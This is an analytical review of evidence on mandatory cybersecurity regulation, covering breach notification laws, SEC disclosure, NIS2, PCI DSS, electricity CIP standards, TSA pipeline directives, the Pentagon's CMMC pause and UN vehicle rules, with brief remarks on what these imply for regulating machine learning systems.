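The GDPR combines security duties with compulsory breach notification, so it is hard to tell which of the two has an effect. In the United States they were introduced separately, which allowed Thaw (2014) to compare them in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*.

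Two federal laws, HIPAA for health care and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for finance, require an organisation to assess its own risks and write a security plan that meets broad goals. Industry helped to draft the detailed rules. From 2003, states also passed breach notification laws, which require almost any organisation to tell people when it has lost their data. These laws usually exempt encrypted data, so in practice they push firms strongly towards encryption in particular.

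Thaw and colleagues interviewed the security chiefs of nine large American organisations in 2008 and 2009. Five, without being asked, named the notification laws as a major influence on their work. One health care organisation had quickly encrypted 40,000 laptops. Another chief complained that money had moved from defences against sophisticated attacks to encrypting data, whether or not anyone used it: "If it moves, encrypt it." Thaw compares the result to a bank that locks its vault and leaves a back window open. Even the encryption might be poor, because the laws defined it so loosely that a flawed version in Microsoft Office 2003 would probably have qualified.

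The planning laws had the opposite weakness, since a security chief who wanted more money couldn't point to anything in them that required it. One chief found it useful to cite the Federal Trade Commission's case against the retailer TJX, which at least identified some practices to avoid. But chiefs liked being free to deal with the threats that worried them most, and general managers relied more on their chiefs because only specialists could judge what "reasonable" security meant.

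A notification law gives a bank no reason to guard its fraud model against poisoning, while a planning law would at least allow the bank to do so if someone there had thought of the risk.

To see which approach prevented more breaches, Thaw analysed 2,107 American incidents from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 were in health care and finance, which already had planning laws, and 1,297 were in other sectors, which mostly faced only the notification laws. Reports rose as the notification laws spread, then began to fall around mid-2008. Thaw assumed that by then everyone who had to report was doing so, and that any further fall reflected better security.

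Breach reports fell nearly four times as fast in other sectors as in health care and finance, where planning laws apply as well as notification laws. Thaw nonetheless concludes that planning and notification together may be up to four times as effective as notification alone. Thaw assumes that every firm has the same incentive to improve and that there is a limit to how far it can go, so the slower group must have started closer to the limit.

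The argument is ingenious but weak. A slow fall is also what one would see if health care and finance were simply bad at improving, and the data can't distinguish the two. The fall in those sectors wasn't even statistically significant (p = 0.12). The starting levels don't help much either. Thaw's fitted lines, with months counted from January 2000, imply the following numbers of reports:

| Sectors | Monthly reports when the decline began | Monthly reports in December 2010 | Change |
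| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health care and finance | 14 | 10 | −28% |
| All others | 27 | 10 | −63% |

By the end of the study period, two sectors with both kinds of law were reporting as many breaches as the rest of the sample combined. These sectors hold a lot of sensitive data, so this doesn't show that the planning laws failed, but it is hard to interpret as a fourfold advantage. Thaw acknowledges that the ratio depends on the starting dates chosen, and that volunteers compiled the incident database largely from news reports and public records requests.

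Later evidence casts doubt on whether notification laws reduce breaches. All 50 states and the District of Columbia had such a law by 2018. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) used the states' different adoption dates to make a difference-in-differences comparison. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches after a state passed its law.

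This is better evidence than Thaw's because it has a comparison group, but Thaw's article contains a reason for caution. Notification laws apply based on where the people whose data was lost live, not where the company is. A retailer in a state without a law already had to notify its Californian customers, and may have improved its security for that reason. The comparison group would then have been partly treated, making a real effect harder to detect. The laws also lead companies to disclose breaches they would otherwise have kept secret, which could hide a fall in the true number.

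The null result may still be right. Disclosure is supposed to work because firms fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined sales at a large US retailer that had suffered a big data breach and found no evidence that revenue declined. This evidence comes from one retailer, and customers might treat a bank differently. But if customers generally stay, a firm that calculates its losses sensibly won't spend much to avoid having to disclose a breach.

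### What the first compulsory disclosures told investors

Investors could pressure companies even though customers don't. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of the first annual reports that companies filed under the SEC's 2023 rules on cyber risk, all from 2024.

The median company kept its existing 26 sentences on cyber risk and added 29, mostly about processes and the roles of the board and managers. The old text had mainly warned that attacks might happen. The new sections also contained less padding than one might expect. A language model's summaries of them were on average 59% shorter than the originals, compared with 79% in an earlier study of the section where managers discuss results.

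However, firms that had suffered attacks or had serious weaknesses in their IT controls didn't write longer or more specific sections than other firms. Firms at greater risk of lawsuits wrote shorter and vaguer ones.

Markets barely reacted to the cybersecurity section of annual reports. In 1,204 cases where the report didn't coincide with an earnings announcement, neither the length nor the detail of the section was measurably related to share-price movements or trading volume. Analysts didn't ask significantly more about cybersecurity on earnings calls. When companies that had forgotten to include the section filed it separately, investors didn't download it noticeably more than other corrections, though only 11 companies did this.

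The result seems to conflict with earlier evidence that disclosing security investment lowers a company's cost of capital. However, the two studies measured different things, and a company could borrow slightly more cheaply without its shares moving in the three days around a filing. Companies in the earlier study could also choose whether to disclose, so investors learned something about a company when it did. They learn less when every company must disclose. Investors may also have known enough already, or may be waiting for the separate reports that companies must now file after a serious incident. Haapamäki and Sihvonen had only one year of data, and investors may learn to use the new sections.

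The study didn't measure security, so it can't show whether the rule reduced breaches. A board that has to describe how it oversees cyber risk may start overseeing it, and industry experts told the researchers that the rule was valuable mainly because it made companies document what they do. But a company that hoped for a reward from the market in 2024 would not have received one. Companies also have a reasonable excuse for being vague, because a detailed account of a bank's defences, or of the tests its fraud model had failed, would help an attacker.

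### Documents without the security

The complaint that rules produce checklists is hard to test. The closest available measure comes from questions about basic tasks in the EU survey that covers the NIS2 directive. Philippou and colleagues found that 30% of organisations had not assessed their cybersecurity in the previous 12 months, and that 28% took more than three months to fix critical software flaws. These are poor results for a group in which 70% named compliance as a reason for their security investment, and the organisations that made no assessment can't know whether that investment is working.

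The figures don't prove that the spending went on paperwork, though. They cover a single point in time, so they can't show whether patching had become faster or slower since the law came in. Half of the organisations named patching as one of the hardest parts of NIS2, ahead of business continuity (49%) and supplier risk (37%). A firm that only wanted paperwork would have no reason to find patching difficult. Philippou and colleagues conclude that the directive is raising standards. A shortage of capacity explains the gaps at least as well as a desire to comply only on paper. The trade publication Professional Security reports that 63% of small firms in the survey struggled with testing and 51% with patching.

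*Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Katulić, Sumina and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups with 11 people from four Croatian companies that install and maintain control systems for factories and energy firms. One participant, speaking mainly about NIS2, predicted that clients would try to get "the necessary paperwork and nothing more", because a 2018 cybersecurity law had not led companies to change much. Another feared that lawyers would end up handling the whole regulation. Several said that tenders rarely included security requirements, so installers had no budget for them.

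In one story from industrial safety, a plant owner hired several companies in turn to analyse the plant's hazards. Three found errors, and the owner kept looking until another declared the plant compliant. A third-party assessment provides little protection if the firm can choose its assessor and discard results it doesn't like.

Participants also described clients who hid attacks. One owner wanted to disguise the cost of replacing equipment infected with ransomware as the cost of installing 100 metres of cable. Such concealment would distort every study that relies on reported breaches, including the work on the GDPR.

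Yet about half of the responses in the focus groups were optimistic. These participants expected NIS2 to make clients invest, mostly because of the fines and managers' personal responsibility, and some participants held both views. Eleven people are too few to establish how common paper compliance is, and they may have been inclined to blame the clients they were describing. Still, their accounts show how it happens: the client wants proof of compliance, the contract doesn't mention security, and nobody checks the system itself.

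### Features of rules that go with better security

The evidence best supports requiring firms to have a short list of basic measures in place before an attack. The Israeli estimates and the hospital research both support this, and neither assumes that paperwork prevents breaches. But one estimate is imprecise, and neither study tested a rule imposed on unwilling firms.

Sectors that have been regulated for longer also tend to have better security. heise online's *Cybersecurity* reports that the strongest performers in ENISA's latest assessment of critical sectors include banking, telecommunications and electricity, all heavily regulated for years. Financial market infrastructures have recently joined them, which ENISA attributes to DORA. Public administration lags behind and often takes months to install security updates. ENISA has also said that legislation encouraged organisations to strengthen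 their security. But banks are wealthy and have always been targets for criminals, so they would probably have better security than government offices under any law. ENISA also helps implement EU cybersecurity law, and its assessment rated the maturity of each sector's practices, not its number of breaches.

The case for combining firm-specific plans with a few fixed requirements is plausible, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. But it rests mainly on Thaw's interviews with only nine security chiefs, all from large organisations, and the breach figures add little support. Certification has a mixed record. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators by Toftegaard, who found that certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, had no consistent effect on technical security.

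Disclosure rules have the least support on their own. The best study of notification laws found no reduction in breaches, and neither the retailer's customers nor the readers of the SEC filings reacted strongly enough to make a company spend more. Fines may work better, judging by the GDPR results and the Croatian installers' expectations, but the GDPR results could be an artefact of reporting, and the installers were only saying what they expected to happen.

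None of these researchers compared a rule whose inspectors read documents with one whose inspectors attack the system, which would be the most useful comparison for machine learning.

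## How payment cards, electricity and pipelines came under mandatory security rules

Private contracts made security rules binding on businesses that take card payments. A law passed after a major blackout did the same for electricity companies, and emergency orders issued after a cyberattack did so for American pipeline operators. These rules all concern conventional cybersecurity, and there is little good evidence of how they affected budgets or breaches. Their histories are still relevant to machine learning because they show what firms did when they could choose which systems a rule covered, and which requirements regulators later had to rewrite.

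### Payment cards: a private rule that firms can't refuse

In the early 2000s, criminals were stealing card numbers in bulk. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks each ran their own security programme for merchants (businesses that accept cards), so a merchant that took several kinds of card faced several lists of requirements. In December 2004 the networks agreed on a single list, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It has 12 main requirements, such as restricting who can see card numbers and testing systems regularly. Unlike electricity and pipelines, card payments did not go through a long voluntary period, and no single disaster led to the mandatory rules.

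The standard binds merchants by contract. The networks set conditions for the banks that process merchants' payments, and those banks set conditions for the merchants. If a merchant breaks the standard, the network can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on. A merchant that refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards, and few shops could survive that.

When thieves copy card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards refund much of the fraud and pay for replacements. The threat of a fine makes the shop take some of that cost into account. The card networks needed no law to impose this arrangement because merchants can hardly do business without them. Most customers have less power over their suppliers. A bank could probably make a small vendor run adversarial tests on its fraud model, but it would struggle to impose the same condition on a frontier developer with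 thousands of other clients.

The largest merchants need a yearly assessment by an approved outside assessor, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard but does not enforce it, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018). The card networks and banks enforce it, but they also earn money from merchants' sales and so have some reason not to cut them off.

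### How many firms stay compliant between audits

Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security assessments, has tracked compliance with PCI DSS since 2008. Its main measure is the share of organisations that still have every required control in place when checked between annual validations. Verizon (2015) found that nearly 80% failed this check. The share that passed rose to 55.4% in 2016, then fell three years in a row to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The card networks have since rewritten the standard, so the 2019 figure may not describe firms today.

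Firms may have become only slightly worse at each requirement even though the share meeting all 12 halved in three years, because a firm that misses one control fails. Suppose a firm has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, and that failures are independent. It will meet all 12 about 54% of the time (0.95¹² = 0.54). If the chance drops to 90%, it will meet all 12 only 28% of the time. These results are close to the actual figures for 2016 and 2019, but the arithmetic is only a rough guide because real failures tend to cluster in badly run firms. Verizon also assesses a different set of firms each year. Its 2015 report covered 1,000 more assessments than the one before, according to Digital Transactions (2015).

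Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) attributes the decline to a lack of long-term strategy and commitment from business leaders. A simpler explanation is that merchants prepare for the annual assessment and relax afterwards. The assessment probably does change practice. In 2013 only 11.1% of firms were fully compliant when assessors first checked, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014), and the others had to fix at least some failures to pass.

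Verizon concedes that passing an assessment proves compliance only at that moment and only for the systems the assessor sampled. This would be a bigger problem for machine learning. If a bank retrains its fraud model every month, an assessor who visits once a year examines only one of the year's twelve models, and someone could poison the training data the week after the visit.

Breach data appears to be strong evidence that compliance protects firms. Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that no victim was fully compliant at the time (*2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary*, 2017). Chance can't explain this, because if just 10% of firms were compliant and compliance made no difference, about 30 of the victims should have been compliant.

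However, the way investigators work could explain much of this. An investigator who arrives after a breach knows that something failed and keeps looking until they find it. An ordinary assessor, who checks a sample of systems in a firm that seems healthy, might have passed the same firm a week earlier. Verizon (2017) also reports that breached firms had lower compliance on 10 of the 12 requirements. This is somewhat better evidence because it shows more than a single missing control, but careful firms probably also protect themselves in ways the standard doesn't cover. A fairer test would compare merchants just above and just below the transaction count at which the networks require an outside assessor, since these merchants should be alike in most other ways.

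Merchants also have some control over how much of the standard applies to them. It covers systems that store, process or transmit card data, so a shop can avoid most of the work by letting a specialist payment company handle the numbers. This is mostly welcome, because the shop no longer holds card data that could be stolen. The risk moves to the payment company, which can afford a security team. Electricity companies could also reduce what their rules covered, but they could do it without making anything safer.

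### Electricity: who decides what is critical

The power grid's first cybersecurity standard was voluntary. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that writes standards to prevent blackouts, introduced it in 2003 as Urgent Action 1200. It covered the security of control centres, and companies certified their own compliance. It remained voluntary until June 2006, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the American grid.

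This period ended after a blackout that hackers did not cause. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power after lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept control-room alarms silent. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards. Congress then made reliability standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and FERC chose NERC to enforce them, as Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Reacts to Grid Cyber Security Threats* (2009) explains. The Act treated cybersecurity as part of reliability and allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC submitted eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in August 2006, and FERC approved them in January 2008.

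The first of these, CIP-002-1, required each company to list its critical assets (equipment whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid) and then the computers essential to running them. The other seven standards were mostly about protecting those computers. A company therefore had little more to do unless it listed an asset such as a power station, in which case it took on a lot of work and could be fined for doing it badly.

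Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry in April 2009 about what companies had declared for the second half of 2008. The table gives the main figures from his letter, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009).

| Companies | Share listing at least one critical asset |
| --- | --- |
| All that responded | 31% |
| Owners and operators of power stations | 29% |
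| Owners of transmission lines | Under 63% |

The overall figure wasn't alarming in itself, because most of the companies on NERC's register are small and own nothing that the wider grid depends on. The other two figures were much harder to explain. More than a third of the companies that own high-voltage lines had apparently concluded that the grid didn't depend on any of their equipment.

Self-interest is the obvious explanation, but Assante also described how engineers could reach the same answer honestly. Engineers design the grid to survive the failure of its largest single component. Suppose a region has four power stations and can cope with losing any one. An engineer who considers them one at a time will find none critical, yet an attacker who gets into all four through the same software can black out the region. Assante added that an attacker may misuse equipment as well as switch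 it off, which a conventional reliability study would not consider.

FERC (2009) called the survey results a significant concern. It recalled that when it approved the standards, it had found that they left companies "significant discretion" over what was critical. It had told NERC to add outside review of the lists, but NERC had not yet done so when companies filled in the survey.

### Seven years to close the loophole

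NERC tried persuasion first. Assante asked companies to assume that every asset was critical until they could rule it out, instead of starting with an empty list and adding to it. Audits of the lists began in July 2009. In December, NERC used its *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) to urge companies to review their lists before a revised version of the standards took effect. It promised that compliance deadlines for anything they added before April 2010 would run from April. The concession was sensible because a company that corrected its list might otherwise have been admitting that it was already late.

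NERC then moved to take the decision away from companies. Its board approved Version 4 of the standards in January 2011, and NERC (2011) asked FERC to approve it too. Version 4 replaced each company's own risk assessment with fixed criteria. For example, it classed as critical any power station with a capacity of 1,500 megawatts or more at one site, and transmission facilities that ran at 500 kilovolts or more. Version 4 never took effect because Version 5 replaced it first. Version 5 also uses fixed criteria but sorts computer systems into high, medium and low impact, so that a system with a minor role still needs basic protection. Companies had to follow it from July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter.

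Fixed criteria are much easier to audit, since an inspector can look up a power station's capacity. But, as Assante's argument implies, they can miss stations that are dangerous if attacked together. A threshold of 1,500 megawatts excludes a 1,400-megawatt station, yet an attacker who reached ten such stations through a shared supplier would control far more power than the largest station produces. The low-impact category in Version 5 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

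A rule that let firms list their own critical machine learning models would probably run into both problems. A bank could reasonably decide that it can manage for a day without its fraud model, credit model or customer assistant, and so list none of them, even if all three depend on the same outside provider. The AI Act already gives firms some say over scope, because its exemption for fraud detection depends on how the bank describes the model's main use. A regulator could set thresholds instead, but a model's size or the amount of computing it needs is a poor guide to the harm an attack on it would do, whereas a power station's capacity does at least measure how much electricity would be lost.

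The survey helps show how companies interpreted the rule, but it doesn't measure spending or security. A longer list in a later year would show that the rules covered more equipment, but we would need other evidence to show that the grid was harder to break into.

### Pipelines: two orders in ten weeks

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, is also responsible for the security of American pipelines. It issued voluntary guidelines in 2010 and 2011 and updated them in 2018 and April 2021. Its staff also visited operators that agreed to a review and asked 150 questions about their security planning. At about 21 visits a year, visiting each of the 100 largest operators once would take nearly five years. TSA never tracked how many operators followed the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity: Considerations on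 Regulatory Harmonization* (2026).

In May 2021, a month after the last update, a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware. The company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week to protect the systems that control the flow of fuel, and drivers on the East Coast queued for petrol. The incident fits the earlier case for binding rules quite well, because much of the harm fell on people who had no contract with Colonial.

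In an emergency, TSA can issue security directives without consulting anyone or comparing costs with benefits. It used this power on 27 May, less than three weeks after the attack, according to *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. The first directive was modest, requiring operators of critical pipelines to report incidents within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator whom the government could reach at any time, and assess their own security against the voluntary guidelines.

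A second directive in July went much further, requiring a long list of protective measures, a plan for responding to attacks and a yearly third-party review of each operator's network design. TSA sent it directly to the operators and restricted it from public disclosure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Issues Second Security Directive for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2021). There were good reasons not to publish a list of defences that pipelines might lack, but secrecy also kept outside engineers from pointing out mistakes.

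### From prescribed measures to required outcomes

Operators soon objected, and in December 2021 TSA changed the deadlines for installing software updates on office computers. In July 2022 it replaced the prescribed measures altogether. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) acknowledges that the original requirements had limited operators' ability to adapt them to their own systems and to use newer defences. An update that is routine on an office computer can be risky on a machine that opens valves, so a single list of measures was likely to suit some operators poorly.

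The revised directive requires four outcomes, which DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) sets out:

- Pipeline controls must be able to keep running safely if an attacker gets into the office network.
- Unauthorised people must not be able to get into critical systems.
- Operators must monitor those systems continuously for threats.
- Operators must install security updates "in a timely manner", based on risk.

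The last of these is the same vague phrase that Healey criticised in the Pentagon's guidance, but TSA largely avoids the problem by making each operator write a plan that describes its measures and schedule. Once TSA has approved the plan, inspectors check the operator against it. One operator might commit to two weeks and another to a month for a system that is dangerous to interrupt, and both would know in advance what the inspector expected.

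Getting the plans approved was slow. Three pipeline companies interviewed by TSA (2026) generally said that the first plans, between 2021 and 2023, often needed several revisions because operators were confused about the requirements and how much detail to give. TSA cleared up the confusion in individual meetings, and every operator covered by the directive now has an approved plan. The sample is very small, and the companies were talking to their own regulator, so they may have understated the problems.

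This method could suit machine learning because the rule wouldn't have to name particular defences. A bank could propose how it will check its training data and how often it will attack its own fraud model, and a supervisor could approve the plan and then inspect the results. But this takes a lot of expert time. TSA expects to spend 32 hours a year reviewing changes to each operator's main plan, 4 hours on the operator's plan for testing its defences and 48 hours on an inspection. For 100 operators, this comes to 8,400 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. Overseeing 10,000 firms at the same rate would take about 400 staff, all of whom would have to understand attacks on models. The approach is therefore much more realistic for a handful of frontier developers than for every firm that uses machine learning.

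TSA can manage with so few staff because it decides which pipelines are critical, mostly by the amount of energy they carry. The 100 it supervises transport 85% of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids. Operators still identify their own critical computer systems, much as electricity companies did, but under the proposed permanent rule they would have to do so in a plan that TSA approves. That approval would provide the kind of outside review that FERC ordered for electricity in 2008. An operator that listed no critical systems would still need a plan for responding to attacks.

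### Whether haste was the problem

Taking more time would not necessarily have given TSA better rules. FERC reviewed the electricity standards for more than a year, and they still took effect with a loophole that FERC had noticed. TSA had to replace the central requirements of its second directive after barely a year, and operators wasted effort on plans that they had to rewrite. But TSA made the correction that quickly partly because a directive normally lasts only a year and someone has to decide whether to renew it. In Industrial Cyber's *TSA directives enhance oil and gas pipeline cybersecurity*, TSA official Scott Gorton says that directives are meant to be temporary and that TSA modifies them as needed.

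Pipelines still lack a permanent security rule. TSA proposed one in November 2024, covering 115 of about 2,105 pipeline systems as well as railways and some bus companies, but had not finalised it by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Trump administration's order to reduce regulation could delay it. In the meantime, TSA keeps renewing the emergency directive, most recently in May 2025 according to its own list. An operator that expects a rule to lapse may put off the most expensive improvements, such as rebuilding its network to separate office systems properly from pipeline controls, although five years of renewals have probably made waiting less attractive.

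TSA can impose civil penalties and refuse to approve a plan. It is unclear how much the directives have raised spending. TSA estimates that each operator spends about 800 hours a year, at a cost of roughly $75,000, keeping its plans and records up to date. It forecasts that the permanent rule will cost pipelines $580 million over ten years, discounted at 7% a year, which is about $720,000 a year for each of the 115 systems. The two estimates cover different duties and slightly different groups, but they suggest that TSA expects most of the money to go on security work rather than documents.

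These are forecasts of compliance costs, and people outside the government can't easily compare them with what operators spent, because TSA treats the plans and assessment reports as confidential. Its voluntary reviews may partly record how operators protected themselves before the attack, but it doesn't publish those either. A regulator preparing rules for machine learning could avoid this problem by surveying firms' defences and budgets before the rules take effect, then surveying the same firms again afterwards.

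## How defence suppliers, carmakers and medical device makers came under mandatory security rules

The Pentagon can withhold a contract over poor security, and the authorities that approve cars and medical devices can keep a product off the market. Refusing a sale is easier than shutting down a power company or pipeline operator, which a regulator can fine but can hardly close for having a poor security plan. The rules for defence suppliers, carmakers and medical device makers mainly concern conventional cybersecurity. Defence offers the most evidence on spending, because in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended outside checks that it had been preparing since 2019, and a survey then asked suppliers what they did with their budgets.

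### Defence suppliers and self-attestation

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, shares sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, with its suppliers. A standard contract clause requires suppliers to protect this information, and it gave them until the end of 2017 to adopt NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security controls. The rule was binding from the start, but suppliers attested to their own compliance and the department rarely checked.

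In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general visited a group of contractors and found they did not consistently follow the standard. Some did not enforce strong passwords or require a second proof of identity at login. From late 2020, suppliers also had to score themselves and file the result. A perfect score is 110, each missing control subtracts one, three or five points, and the lowest possible score is −203.

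A firm can get its score wrong without meaning to mislead. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC assessors, had to meet the same standard and admits that its own self-assessments lacked rigour. It says that security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor performance. The Cyber AB exists because of third-party assessment and defends it, but its admission is more believable because it is unflattering.

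The Pentagon began the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. For most suppliers, CMMC adds hardly any new security controls and mainly changes who checks the existing ones. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, the programme was largely on hold from 2022 until late 2024 while officials finished the regulations. CMMC requirements began appearing in contracts in November 2025, in the first of four planned phases.

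| Phase | Planned date | Main change | Position after July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | November 2025 | Suppliers assess themselves and affirm the result every year | In force |
| II | November 2026 | Independent assessors check most suppliers that hold sensitive information | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessors check suppliers with the most sensitive information | Suspended |
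| IV | November 2028 | The requirements apply to all contractors and subcontractors | Suspended |

### What certification costs and how many firms were ready

When the Pentagon issued its rule in 2024, it estimated that a third-party assessment would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. The estimate left out the cost of the 110 controls because suppliers already had to have them.

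The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms, estimated much higher costs. Regulatory Oversight (2026), a law firm's blog, reports them as up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs a third-party assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The second figure must cover much more than completing the self-assessment. If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, the third-party assessment accounts for about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total, so suspending it leaves most of the cost in place.

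The high figures also suggest that many small firms had not spent enough to meet the standard under self-attestation. A supplier that had adopted all 110 controls by 2017 would have had little left to buy in 2026. Some of what firms call the cost of certification is probably the cost of controls they had already promised to adopt.

Few defence suppliers were ready. The Pentagon estimated that 220,000 to 300,000 companies supply it and that about 80,000 would need third-party assessment (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). In an October 2025 report from CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared. By August 2026, about 2,000 had certificates, or 2.5% of the 80,000. Not all of the others needed one by November, because the requirement would have reached firms gradually as the Pentagon awarded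 contracts.

There may not have been enough assessors either. Each firm needs a new assessment every three years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), so 80,000 firms would need nearly 27,000 a year. The 2,000 certificates took about a year and a half, or around 1,300 a year. The Cyber AB counts more than 1,100 certified assessors. At full scale, each would have to complete about 24 assessments a year alone, or take part in 48 if they worked in pairs. That seems hard but not impossible, and the Cyber AB expects enough capacity by the end of 2028. Part of the backlog may also reflect firms putting off the work.

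### Why the Pentagon suspended the outside checks

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later milestones of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. In its official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War said "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* that industry executives had given the same warning about small suppliers. The claim is plausible, since tougher data protection enforcement in the UK also seems to have reduced the number of new firms in the industries most exposed to it. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion a year and lists the shortage of assessors among the reasons for the pause.

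The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of the assessment firms are also small businesses, and that they met the same standard without defence contracts to pay for it. But these are mostly firms of security specialists, and a machine shop with twelve employees would find the work much harder.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has a different objection, which applies to firms of any size. She argues that an assessment shows how secure a supplier was on one day, and that it concerns data, so it does little to protect the machinery on a production line. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). More than half of the 1,100 responses to a public consultation supported the pause, although firms that found the rule expensive had the most reason to respond. Third-party assessors asked how the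 Pentagon would now know whether suppliers were following the standard, and Davies conceded that it had not yet resolved this.

NIST SP 800-171 is meant to keep information confidential, so a supplier with a perfect score could still have poisoned training data.

The Pentagon formalised the pause in September. In late October its task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

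### What suppliers did with their budgets

If the prospect of an outside check makes firms spend more, removing it should make them spend less. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey of suppliers by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments. About 20% had paused their spending on certification and another 3% had reduced it. Most reported no change in spending on security itself, with the share ranging from 75% to 84% across various technologies and kinds of work.

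The simplest reading is that the pause cut spending on proof of security but left most spending on security itself unchanged, which would fit the Pentagon's view that outside checks add cost without adding much protection. The survey is better evidence of the effect of delaying checks than of never introducing them, because the underlying standard still applied, suppliers still had to affirm their compliance, and many probably expected the checks to return. A few weeks is also too short for most firms to rewrite a budget.

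The sample also seems very small. The published percentages fit a survey of about 64 firms, in which 3.1% would be two firms and 20.3% would be thirteen. Even if the sample were random, the true share that paused certification spending could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Firms that answer an assessor's survey are unlikely to be a random sample.

Large contractors may have kept pressing subcontractors to get certified during the government's pause. Only 23% of the large contractors surveyed were relaxing their certification requirements for subcontractors, while 40% hadn't decided. Among subcontractors, 77% had heard nothing about the pause from the company above them in the supply chain. Private customers can therefore keep a rule in effect after the government pauses it, at least for a while.

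### Penalties for false attestation

With outside checks suspended, the False Claims Act is the main threat to a supplier that overstates its security. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm that never checks its security can still be liable. Whistleblowers can start a case and keep a share of the money recovered. The cases are usually civil and usually end in a settlement.

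Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. Raytheon and a related company paid $8.4 million in 2025. MORSECORP, a smaller contractor, paid $4.6 million the same year. It had reported a cybersecurity score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the real score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

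The 246-point gap shows how unreliable a self-reported score can be, but one case can't show how common such gaps are. The case also shows how the government tends to find such errors, since a whistleblower brought it and no routine inspection had caught the error in more than two years. With only a handful of cyber settlements a year among tens of thousands of suppliers, a firm might reasonably think it was unlikely to be caught. The Cyber AB argues that the threat of the Act had already failed to make self-assessment reliable.

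Lawyers disagree about whether the pause raises the risk. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) describes the risk as unchanged, because contractors' duties are the same. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks it has risen, because an assessor's report would have given an honest contractor independent evidence of its compliance. Law360's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* adds that suppliers can postpone only a limited set of controls, for no more than 180 days, yet must affirm their status to stay eligible for contracts. Law firms have a commercial interest in warning about legal risk, but Holland & Knight's argument makes sense, because a third-party assessment gives a careful firm some protection.

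### Cars: no approval, no sale

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Industry bodies and the US road safety regulator published voluntary guidance the following year, and a United Nations group began work on a binding rule.

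The result was UN Regulation 155. Countries adopted it in June 2020, and it came into force in January 2021. The EU applied it to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to every new vehicle from July 2024. Japan and South Korea also use it. The United States isn't part of the underlying agreement and still relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

A carmaker must pass two checks to get the approval it needs to sell a car. First, an approval authority, or a technical body working for it, examines the company's cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and deal with risks from the design stage and throughout the cars' working life. If the system passes, the company gets a certificate that lasts up to three years. The company must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks, including those from its suppliers, and tested its protections. An annex to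 the rules lists threats to consider, such as forged messages and tampered software updates.

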